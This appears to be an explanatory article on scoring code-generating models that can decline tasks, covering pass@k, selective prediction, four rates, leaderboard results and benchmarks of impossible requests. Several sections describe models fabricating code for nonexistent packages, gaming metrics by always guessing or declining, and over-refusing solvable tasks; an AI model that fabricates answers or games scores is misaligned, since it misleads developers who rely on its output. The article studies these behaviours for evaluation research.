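# Measuring hallucination and coverage together when a code-generating model can decline to answer

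## Why a coding benchmark needs a third outcome besides pass and fail

A code generation benchmark is a set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. Each task has a description and a set of tests. The model writes a program from the description, and the program passes or fails the tests. If the model responds "I can't solve this" instead, that counts as a fail, the same as a program that looks right but is wrong.

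Once a model may decline a task, there are three outcomes to count (correct, wrong and declined), and one percentage can't describe them. A model that solves 60 tasks out of 100 and declines the other 40 has the same pass rate as one that solves 60 and delivers 40 faulty programs, but the difference is large for people who have to work with the programs. To tell such models apart, researchers have borrowed from selective prediction, a line of statistical work from the 1950s on machines that may withhold an answer. Most studies of language models that decline concern factual questions, and the work on code is newer.

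### Pass, fail and pass@k

HumanEval is an early and much-copied code benchmark. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because the public code on which models train already contains solutions to most published exercises. The model receives the first line of a function and a short English description of what the function should do, but not the unit tests. These tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, call the finished function with chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones.

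Tests replaced an older method that compared the text of a generated program with that of a reference solution. Very different programs can do the same job, so a close match is weak evidence that a program works. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same description yields a different program each time. The usual score, pass@k, takes account of this: it is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. To estimate it for one task, Chen and colleagues generate n programs, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. Then

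pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c failed programs) ÷ (ways to choose k of all n programs)

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs, picked at random from those generated for a task, works. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, where 21/252 is the chance that all five picked programs fail. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all tasks.

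Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues were testing, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. In the second figure, a problem counts as fully solved even if 99 of its 100 programs are faulty. Chen and colleagues point out that this metric, pass@k, amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of the k programs, but a programmer with an autocomplete tool has no such oracle.

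A pass also means only that the program passed the tests it was given. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) compared models' scores on HumanEval with their scores on a version with more thorough tests. Almost all the scores dropped, pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, because the added tests caught wrong programs that had passed the original ones.

### What a refusal saves the user

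In an invented task, a model must write a program that splits a bill of `total` cents among `n` people so that the shares are whole cents, add up to the total and differ by at most one cent. Here are two programs a model might produce.

```python
# correct
def split(total, n):
    share, extra = divmod(total, n)
    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (n - extra)

# plausible and wrong
def split(total, n):
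    return [round(total / n)] * n
```

The second program is shorter and reads well. It splits 900 cents among three people correctly, but given 1,000 cents it returns three shares of 333 and loses a cent. It would still pass a test suite that contained only amounts divisible by three. The third possible response is "I can't solve this", which doesn't split the bill but also doesn't give the user faulty code that could end up in an invoicing system.

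In *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that a model should be able to decline to answer because developers have to read and test a program to find out that it is faulty, and they often have no test environment during development. The paper cites an estimate, which it did not test, that reading a program takes ten times as long as writing it. Its system, HonestCoder, samples several programs for a requirement and checks how similar they are. If they differ too much, it shows the user a refusal and none of the code.

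An invented package name can do worse than waste a developer's time, because an attacker who registers the name can deliver code to every developer who runs the suggested install command. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked models to load settings with dotenv-vault-lite, a nonexistent package supposedly on npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers install other people's code. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 671 billion parameters, supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. Of the 17 models in the study, 16 fabricated something for that request.

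The value of a refusal depends on who would otherwise find the model's error, and when. Where a reliable check is available, a wrong program wastes little more than computing time, and a model does better to keep guessing. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave one model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues. The share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56%, with the projects' own tests used to identify the correct attempts. Refusals would only have hindered the model there. But a lot of software has no such check. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) lists user interfaces, distributed systems and real-time systems among the places where functional tests are hard to write. The value of a refusal also depends on how much work it leaves undone, since a model could avoid every error by declining every task, which would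 make it useless.

### Two reasons to decline

The bill-splitting task has a solution, so a model's best reason for declining it is that its answer would probably be wrong. If the task instead required three *equal* shares of 1,000 cents, in whole cents, it would have no solution, and the only right response would be to say so.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, makes the same distinction. A model may decline because the query is unanswerable or incomplete, or because the model is likely to answer wrongly. The survey adds a third ground, human values, for requests that a model should turn down because an answer would do harm. This third ground belongs to safety testing and has no bearing on whether the model can write the program.

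Dasu and colleagues study the first ground. They wrote 270 requests that nobody can satisfy as stated, because they involve packages that don't exist, algorithms that would break a proven mathematical limit, or constraints that contradict each other. Across the 17 models tested, 54% of responses were ungrounded code, meaning code that relies on something that does not exist or cannot hold. Only 31% were refusals. The rest were other sound answers, such as correcting a misspelled package name. All 17 were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and some dated from 2023, so the average is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. But an ordinary benchmark could not detect this failing at all, because every task in it has a solution.

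*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition for the second ground. It uses H@k, the probability that k sampled programs are all wrong, which for a single task is one minus pass@k. Under this definition, the model should decline when H@k exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. With a tolerance of 0.8, it should decline any task on which k attempts would all fail more than 80% of the time. In the earlier example, with 3 passing programs out of 10, H@5 is about 0.08, so the model should answer.

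The two grounds for declining therefore need different answer keys. Splitting 1,000 cents into three equal whole-cent shares is impossible for every model. But whether a model should attempt a hard, solvable task depends on the model, so the answer changes with the next release. It also depends on k and the tolerance, which the evaluator chooses.

An ambiguous task description has no single correct program, but asking the user one question may resolve the ambiguity. In *When to Answer and When to Defer*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) therefore propose treating declining as a step toward a solution. If the description lacks information, their proposed system would try to clarify it. If the model lacks outside knowledge, such as how an unfamiliar library works, the system would supply documentation. If the task is too hard for the model, the system would break it into smaller parts and decline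 permanently only if doubt remained.

### Selective prediction

A selective predictor combines an ordinary predictor, which produces an answer to every input, with a selection rule, which either releases that answer or replaces it with "don't know". In most systems the rule compares a confidence score with a cut-off. Raising the cut-off makes the system answer less often and, if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct, reduces the share of its answers that are wrong.

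The idea of letting a system decline to answer began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, described a recogniser with one channel for each character and another for rejection, and derived the design with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 among the earliest in the field. They studied which combinations of error and coverage (the share of inputs answered) any learning method could achieve. They also noted that rejecting every input gives an error of zero, which is why a low error rate is uninformative unless coverage is also known.

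Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to the kind of network that underlies today's language models. They chose the cut-off for a trained image classifier so that its error would stay below a target with a stated probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier declined to answer for about 40% of the images. For the rest, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from its top five guesses at most 2% of the time.

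Researchers then applied selective prediction to text, and Jeong, Kim and Park (2025) extended it to programs in *Selective Code Generation for Functional Guarantees*. Their generator returns either code or "I don't know". Correctness is harder to judge for code than for image labels, because a code generator can produce endlessly many programs instead of picking from a fixed list, and people find it hard to tell by eye whether two programs do the same thing. Jeong and colleagues therefore had to generate large numbers of tests automatically to judge correctness. Every measurement of selective behaviour on code depends on tests in this way.

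### Two meanings of "hallucination"

In everyday use, a language model hallucinates when it makes something up. Researchers who work on code use the word in both a broad and a narrow sense.

Broadly defined, a hallucination is any program that fails to do what the prompt asked. Voronkova and colleagues adopt this definition, arguing that in practice it matters whether the code is correct, whatever the cause of the failure. Zhou and colleagues, like Jeong and colleagues, use almost the same definition, applying the term to code that is plausible but functionally incorrect.

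The narrow sense of "hallucination" covers only ungrounded code. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) starts from Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook definition of a hallucination as a response that is unfaithful to the facts of the world. For a program, those facts include which libraries exist and what functions they offer. Calling a function that a library lacks is therefore a hallucination, but a syntax error isn't, just as a grammatical mistake doesn't make an English sentence false. Dasu and colleagues also use the narrow sense and extend it to false claims about what an algorithm can do.

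The rounding program above is a hallucination in the broad sense and an ordinary bug in the narrow one. The choice of definition can greatly change the reported hallucination rate. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small model from 2023, failed 41% of HumanEval, and in the broad sense all of those failures are hallucinations. On the 91 solvable tasks in Dasu and colleagues' study, the same model hallucinated 11% of the time in the narrow sense. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but a table could list both as hallucination rates.

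When a benchmark already counts correct, wrong and declined responses, counting hallucinations in the broad sense adds nothing, because that sense just means "wrong". Counting them in the narrow sense does add information, but it takes extra work because a failed test doesn't show whether the cause was a slip or an invention. Some inventions don't cause a failure at all. Of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues collected, 43% were code that could compile and run, with the falsehood in a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation.

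### Four meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" is worse, because its meanings come from separate fields and all of them turn up in work on code generation.

| Field | What coverage measures | What 80% coverage means |
|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Share of tasks that the model answers | The model answers 80 of 100 tasks and declines 20 |
| Repeated sampling | Share of tasks that at least one of many samples solves | For 80 of 100 tasks, some sample passes |
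| Software testing | Share of a program's lines that its tests execute | The tests run 80 of 100 lines |
| Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of candidate answers | How often the set contains a correct answer | For 80 of 100 tasks, a correct answer is in the set |

The first two meanings of "coverage" are the easiest to confuse, since both are shares of a benchmark's tasks. When Rathnasuriya and Yang report accuracy above 70% at 80% coverage, they mean the model answered 80% of the tasks and got more than 70% of those right. Brown and colleagues use the second meaning, and note that in coding it is the same as pass@k. On a set of competitive programming problems, they found that the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was 0.02% with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. If the model submitted a program every time, its coverage in the first sense was 100% in both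 cases.

From here on, coverage means the share of tasks that a model answers, whether correctly or incorrectly, and pass@k means the quantity that Brown and colleagues call coverage.

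## The four rates, and how each can be gamed alone

To score a model that may decline, an evaluator counts the tasks it answers correctly (C), answers wrongly (W) and declines (A), so the total number of tasks is N = C + W + A. The four rates that summarise these counts are the pass rate, coverage, abstention rate and hallucination rate. A trivial strategy can produce a good value for any one of them. "Hallucination rate" can also mean at least three different ratios.

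### The formulas

The first three rates are shares of all tasks.

- Pass rate = C/N, the share of tasks that the model solves. Question-answering benchmarks call this number accuracy.
- Coverage = (C + W)/N, the share of tasks that the model answers.
- Abstention rate = A/N, the share of tasks that the model declines, which is one minus the coverage.

A hallucination rate, in the broad sense of the word, has the wrong answers on top. Evaluators divide them by three different totals.

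- Overall error rate = W/N. This is how often someone who submits a task gets a wrong answer.
- Selective error rate = W/(C + W). This is how often an answer is wrong when the model gives one.
- Guess rate on misses = W/(W + A). Of the tasks that the model fails to solve, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

All three are in use. OpenAI's 2025 blog post *Why language models hallucinate* reports wrong answers as a share of all questions and calls this the rate of hallucination. Jeong, Kim and Park, whose code generator can return "I don't know", use the selective error rate, which statisticians call the selective risk or the false discovery rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the guess rate on misses, adjusted slightly for partly correct answers.

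Selective accuracy, C/(C + W), is one minus the selective error rate. It connects the pass rate to the coverage:

pass rate = coverage × selective accuracy

The pass rate is the coverage times the accuracy on answered tasks, because C/N = (C + W)/N × C/(C + W). A model with a 55% pass rate could therefore answer every task and be right on 55% of them, or answer 75% of the tasks and be right on 73% of those. Similarly, the overall error rate is the coverage times the selective error rate.

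Two numbers are enough to work out all the others. The shares of correct, wrong and declined tasks add up to 1, so any two of them give the third. If p is the pass rate and e is the overall error rate, then:

- coverage = p + e
- abstention rate = 1 − p − e
- selective accuracy = p/(p + e)
- selective error rate = e/(p + e)
- guess rate on misses = e/(1 − p)

Other pairs work too, such as pass rate and coverage, as long as one number doesn't determine the other. Coverage and abstention rate are useless as a pair for this reason, as are selective accuracy and selective error rate. Selective accuracy is also undefined (0/0) for a model that declines everything, and the guess rate on misses is undefined for a model that solves everything.

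### Three models on 200 tasks

Here are three invented models, each tested on the same 200 programming tasks.

| Rate | Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, declined | C, W, A | 120, 80, 0 | 110, 40, 50 | 19, 1, 180 |
| Pass rate | C/N | 60% | 55% | 9.5% |
| Coverage | (C + W)/N | 100% | 75% | 10% |
| Abstention rate | A/N | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Selective accuracy | C/(C + W) | 60% | 73% | 95% |
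| Overall error rate | W/N | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Selective error rate | W/(C + W) | 40% | 27% | 5% |
| Guess rate on misses | W/(W + A) | 100% | 44% | 0.6% |

Model A ranks first and Model C last on pass rate and coverage. The order is reversed on selective accuracy and on all three hallucination rates. Model B never ranks first, but many developers would choose it because it solves nearly six times as many tasks as Model C, and almost as many as Model A with half the errors.

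A model can game the pass rate by always answering. Suppose Model B stopped declining and guessed on its 50 declined tasks. If 10 of the guesses passed and 40 failed, it would have 120 passes, 80 failures and no declined tasks, the same as Model A. Its pass rate would rise by five points, but users would receive 40 more faulty programs. Coverage is even easier to game this way, because an empty function counts as an answer.

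Always declining reduces the overall error rate and the guess rate on misses to zero. Neither a high nor a low abstention rate is good in itself, unlike the other rates. A model can reach 0% by answering everything or 100% by declining everything, and we can't tell from a rate in between whether it declined the right tasks.

A model can game selective accuracy by answering only a few of the easiest tasks. It has to answer some, because selective accuracy is undefined for a model that never answers. Model C answers only 20 easy tasks and gets 95% of them right. One more failure among them would have cut that figure to 90%.

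### A better model with a worse hallucination rate

The three hallucination rates put these models in the same order, but they can rank other models differently. Suppose a new version of Model B solves 10 of the 50 tasks that the old version declined, and nothing else changes. The counts are now 120 correct, 40 wrong and 40 declined. The pass rate has risen from 55% to 60%, but users receive the same number of faulty programs as before.

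The overall error rate stays at 20%. The selective error rate improves from 27% to 25%, because the same 40 errors come from 160 answers instead of 150. The guess rate on misses worsens from 44% to 50%, because the number of unsolved tasks fell from 90 to 80. A company could truthfully announce that its new model hallucinates as much as the old one, less, or more, depending on which rate it reports.

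Conversely, if the original Model B declined 10 of the tasks that it used to solve, its counts would be 100 solved, 40 wrong and 60 declined, and its guess rate on misses would improve from 44% to 40%. The model would be less useful, because it would solve fewer tasks and make the same number of errors.

The guess rate on misses is still worth measuring, because the overall error rate falls whenever a model learns to solve more tasks, even if it keeps guessing at all the rest. A model that solves 90% of a benchmark and guesses at the remainder has an overall error rate of only 10%, but its guess rate on misses is 100%. However, the denominator is a different set of tasks for each model. The tasks a strong model misses are probably harder than those a weak model misses, and may include more where the mistake is difficult to notice. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate.

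### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA

The clearest published example comes from factual question answering. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The prompts didn't include the scoring rules. Another language model sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and not answered. The first three rows of the table below are the published results, and the others follow from the formulas.

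| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong (overall error rate) | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Selective error rate | 57% | 79% |
| Guess rate on misses | 25% | 97% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini is better on all three hallucination rates, but its rate is 21%, 57% or 25% depending on the formula. Although it often declined, 57% of the answers it did give were wrong.

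o4-mini's accuracy lead came from guessing rather than greater knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues added a line to the prompt asking for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points from its first run, but its rate of wrong answers rose by 55.9 points, or almost ten new errors for each new correct answer.

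OpenAI's blog post has slightly different figures, which come from the company's system card for GPT-5. It lists 22% correct, 26% wrong and 52% declined for the model it labels gpt-5-thinking-mini, and 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini. The accuracy gap is smaller in these figures, but o4-mini still has higher accuracy and a far higher error rate.

### AA-Omniscience

The hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis publishes comes from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The benchmark tests factual knowledge, not programming, though software engineering is one of its six subject areas. One question is which type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the delete operator on `super.prop`. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions. The models had no tools and were told to answer only if confident.

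The grading has a fourth outcome, the partly correct answer. If the right figure is 24.8, then 28.0 is incorrect and 25 is partly correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough. With c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a declined answers,

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

So a partly correct answer lowers the rate as much as declining to answer does. On a code benchmark that accepts only programs that pass every test, p is zero and the formula becomes the guess rate on misses.

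At launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, and Jackson and colleagues class it among the models with less knowledge and more reliability. But the 26% applies only to the 84% of questions that Haiku didn't get fully right, so Haiku answered 22% of all questions wrongly and 16% correctly. Grok 4 answered about 39% wrongly and 39% correctly. Leaving partly correct answers aside, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, against 50% of Grok 4's, so Grok 4 was more reliable by this measure.

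Jackson and colleagues also publish a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. They note that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 models tested. They considered this rare in practice because the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

Within a year, a real model came close to it. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the leaderboard for the first version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. With one billion parameters, the model is tiny by current standards. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), it declines the vast majority of the questions and has a net score of −1. Together, these rounded figures imply that it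 answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. Similar-sized models that guess have net scores between −70 and −89, so declining is better than guessing, but the low hallucination rate does not make MiniCPM5-1B a good source of facts.

The larger MiniCPM5-2B shows that a model can answer questions, get most of them wrong and still have a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 29% of the questions, had an accuracy of 8% and had a hallucination rate of 22%. That hallucination rate means it answered about 20% of all questions wrongly, which is roughly seven in ten of those it attempted.

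The current version of the benchmark has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so the scores aren't comparable with the old ones. In early November 2026, before the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came out, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different leader for each measure:

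| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

Two of these numbers determine the rest, so a reader can compare the models in more detail than the leaderboard does. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, combined with its net score, means it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly, and its hallucination rate was roughly 70%. In every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Whether the extra correct answers outweigh the extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

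A lower hallucination rate is an improvement if the pass rate doesn't fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without a loss of accuracy. Without the accuracy finding, indiscriminate declining could have explained the drop.

### Why guessing wins under pass/fail grading

Under pass/fail grading, guessing scores better than declining, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any grader that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know".

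1. Declining earns 0 points for certain.
2. An answer that has probability q of being correct earns 1 point with probability q and 0 otherwise, so on average it earns q points.
3. The proof assumes that the question has at least one acceptable answer and that the number of possible answers is finite. The probabilities of all the possible answers then add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero.
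4. At least one answer therefore earns more than 0 points on average, which beats declining.

In OpenAI's example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right if it guesses a random date and no chance if it says "I don't know." On a pass/fail benchmark, a model likewise does better to submit a program with a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the tests than to decline, even though no developer would want that program.

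An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models. The first never hallucinates and always admits when it is unsure. The second is identical except that it guesses whenever the first would decline. The second model scores higher on pass/fail benchmarks because it gets all the same answers right and adds some lucky guesses.

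The proof doesn't cover requests that nobody can satisfy, such as the 270 that Dasu, Kundu and Tan wrote. Its third step fails for these requests because no program can pass, so guessing and declining both score zero. Pass/fail grading therefore gives a model no reason to prefer one over the other.

Models also don't necessarily do what would maximise their score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers connect the two by using benchmark scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, and so end up selecting for guessing. This is plausible, but their experiments don't measure how strong the effect is. Developers can resist it, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined most of SimpleQA, when accuracy was still the main result usually reported.

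A developer who lets a model decline instead of guessing can lose accuracy. In one of the paper's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of all questions. A leaderboard based on accuracy would show the ten-point loss but not the drop in wrong answers.

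### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, to find out how common pass/fail grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard were collections of existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each had a benchmark of their own. Together they included ten different benchmarks, covering science, mathematics, reasoning, instruction following, conversation and programming. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty.

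The exception was WildBench, which gave a little credit for "I don't know". It uses a language model to grade replies to real users' messages from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, which reasonably describes "I don't know", while a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A model could therefore still score higher by making something up.

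Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields, also reports a calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its success rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error can't replace a hallucination rate. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence in each answer has a calibration error of zero, even though it hallucinates every time.

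Some benchmarks give credit for declining. HELM, the larger project behind HELM Capabilities, includes a test of social bias in which the right answer is often that nobody can tell from the information given. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives one point out of three to a response that declines a factual question. Kalai and colleagues doubt that such tests change much while the best-known leaderboards still count declining as failure. Since their survey, Artificial Analysis has given AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate a 5% weight in its overall Intelligence Index.

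The programming benchmark among the ten is SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 problems that users and developers reported in real software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model has to produce a patch, a change to the project's code that fixes the problem. Kalai and colleagues found that the grading doesn't distinguish between an incorrect patch and a response that expresses uncertainty. Newer coding benchmarks can have the same limitation. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, sets tasks that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer. According to Artificial Analysis, a task passes only if every test passes, so a broken solution and a response saying the model couldn't complete the task both score zero.

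A score of this kind gives only one of the two numbers a reader needs. To get the other, someone has to sort the failed responses into wrong and declined.

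## Choosing tasks that a model should and should not decline

Sorting a model's failures into wrong and declined isn't enough to show whether it declined the right tasks, because that also depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. If every task has a solution, as in HumanEval, the benchmark can't test whether the model declines impossible requests.

A benchmark made up only of impossible requests has the opposite weakness, because a script that always printed "I can't solve this" would get a perfect score. An evaluator therefore needs both solvable and impossible tasks, and the two kinds need to look alike. If all the impossible tasks concerned cryptography and all the solvable ones concerned sorting, a model could score perfectly by declining anything that mentioned a cipher.

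### Pairs that differ by a small edit

A benchmark should pair each impossible task with a solvable one that differs from it as little as possible. For example, 1,000 cents cannot be split into three equal whole-cent shares, but 900 cents can. A model that declines the first task and solves the second is probably responding to the arithmetic, because the tasks differ only in the amount.

Dasu and colleagues built the solvable tasks, or controls, for *Refusing the Impossible* in this way. One impossible task is to write a Java module that guarantees agreement among networked computers even if messages can take any length of time and one computer may crash. A theorem in distributed computing rules this out. The matching control lets the module assume some limit on delays and use timeouts, which makes the task solvable. Another control replaces an invented Rust package with a real one. The design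 follows safety tests such as XSTest, which pair prompts that a model should refuse with harmless prompts that look similar.

The study has 270 requests of the first kind and only 91 controls, so most of the requests have no partner.

### Recall, over-refusal and precision

Three rates describe how well a model chooses what to decline.

- Abstention recall = impossible tasks declined ÷ all impossible tasks
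- Over-refusal rate = solvable tasks declined ÷ all solvable tasks
- Abstention precision = impossible tasks declined ÷ all tasks declined

Suppose a benchmark has 100 impossible and 100 solvable tasks, and a model declines 60 of the impossible ones and 5 of the solvable ones. Its recall is 60%, its over-refusal rate is 5% and its precision is 60/65, or 92%.

Recall alone is easy to game, because a model that declines every task has a recall of 100%. The over-refusal rate reveals this, since it would also be 100%. Precision is a weaker safeguard. A model that declines everything has a precision equal to the share of tasks that are impossible, which would be a seemingly good 75% on Dasu and colleagues' set. A model can also reach 100% precision by declining one obviously impossible task and answering all the others.

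"Recall" has two definitions in this literature. The formula in Wen and colleagues' survey adds wrong answers to solvable tasks to the denominator. If the model above got 30 of the solvable tasks wrong, its recall by that formula would be 60/130, or 46%, although it handled the impossible tasks the same way. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Arctic science, uses this broader formula and points out the difference. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the simpler formula and reports over-refusal next to it. This is clearer because each rate depends on only one kind of task.

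Declining a solvable task isn't always a mistake, because the model might have answered it incorrectly. Controls should therefore be easy enough that the model would normally solve them. For harder tasks, the evaluator can run the model again without the option to decline (a forced-answer run) to see which of the declined tasks it could have solved. The evaluator then needs a different answer key for abstention precision, as with CodeRefuser, Zhou and colleagues' system for declining tasks that are too hard for a model.

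### How models handle impossible programming requests

Dasu and colleagues wrote each of the 270 requests by hand, with a one-sentence note on what is wrong with it or what a good response would do. The requests cover six programming languages and 24 categories of trap. Seventeen open-weight models answered each request and each control once, producing 6,137 responses. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses using the notes. It counted a warning followed by the impossible code as a hallucination.

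The models may have set a high bar for refusing to avoid turning away good requests, which would explain the low refusal rate (31% against 54% for ungrounded code). In the controls, they turned away a good request only once in 1,547 responses. Of all control responses, 95% were correct and 5% contained hallucinations. Precision was therefore above 99.9%, but recall was low.

MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, hallucinated on 23% of the requests and refused 60%, while CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023, hallucinated on 90% and refused 3%.

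The 31% refusal rate slightly understates recall, because some of the 270 requests have a good answer that isn't a refusal, such as correcting a misspelled package name or solving a variant of a textbook problem for which the textbook solution is wrong. The published rates imply that about 46 requests belong to the group that includes such requests. Models rarely hallucinated on that group, and without it the overall hallucination rate would be a little over 60%.

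A bigger model also helps more with some groups of requests than with others. The table gives hallucination rates by model size, in billions of parameters (B).

| Type of request | Example | Up to 7B | 14B–32B | 80B and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibility | Count the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible software that doesn't exist | Use the npm package `express-fastrouter` | 88% | 71% | 61% |
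| The npm and Rust packages among these | Use the Rust package `serde_ultra` | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Typos, mix-ups and open tasks | Use a misspelled Python package | 34% | 10% | 13% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities but only somewhat better at recognising invented software. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671B, fabricated something for all 22 invented npm and Rust packages. gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B give the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in size. Both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger one hallucinated less on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no less on invented software (80% against 79%).

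A likely reason is that textbooks explain why an algorithm can't exist, but nobody lists the names of packages that were never published. A model without access to the package registry has to infer that a package doesn't exist from never having seen its name. MiniMax-M3 did this best, with a rate of 50% on npm and Rust packages, but it also ran out of output space before answering on 28 of the 361 tasks, including 8 solvable ones. The comparison by size is also flawed, because the models up to 32B ran in a compressed form that can lower quality and the larger ones didn't. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from the difference in compression.

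The effect of invented names also differs by ecosystem. Models fabricated code for 94% of the npm requests, 63% of those for Python's package registry and 33% of those for Java. Overall, the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of model explained only 15%. An evaluator could therefore change the headline hallucination rate more by choosing different requests than by choosing different models.

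The wording of a request also matters. Dasu and colleagues wrote each request in one of ten phrasings. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests phrased as examples for internal documentation, compared with 44% of those phrased as a quick question and 43% of those phrased as coming from someone learning the language. Requests that mentioned a deadline or a tech lead's instructions fell in between. The gap between the documentation phrasing and the two lowest is about 21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 34. Because each request appeared in only one phrasing, some of the gap may come from the requests themselves. Testing every request in all ten phrasings would settle this. At a minimum, both requests in a pair need the same phrasing, because otherwise a difference in the model's responses could be due to tone.

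Requests of this kind can also go out of date. Anyone can register an unused package name, which would make a refusal wrong, so an evaluator has to check the registries again before each run. Some of the theoretical requests have no known solution but haven't been proved impossible, such as a request for a polynomial-time algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT.

### Vague bug reports and doubtful patches

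*Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) introduces BouncerBench. The benchmark uses real bug reports from SWE-bench, many of which are too vague to act on, whereas Dasu and colleagues invented their requests. It is named after the "bouncers" it tests, which are filters that reject bad requests or bad answers.

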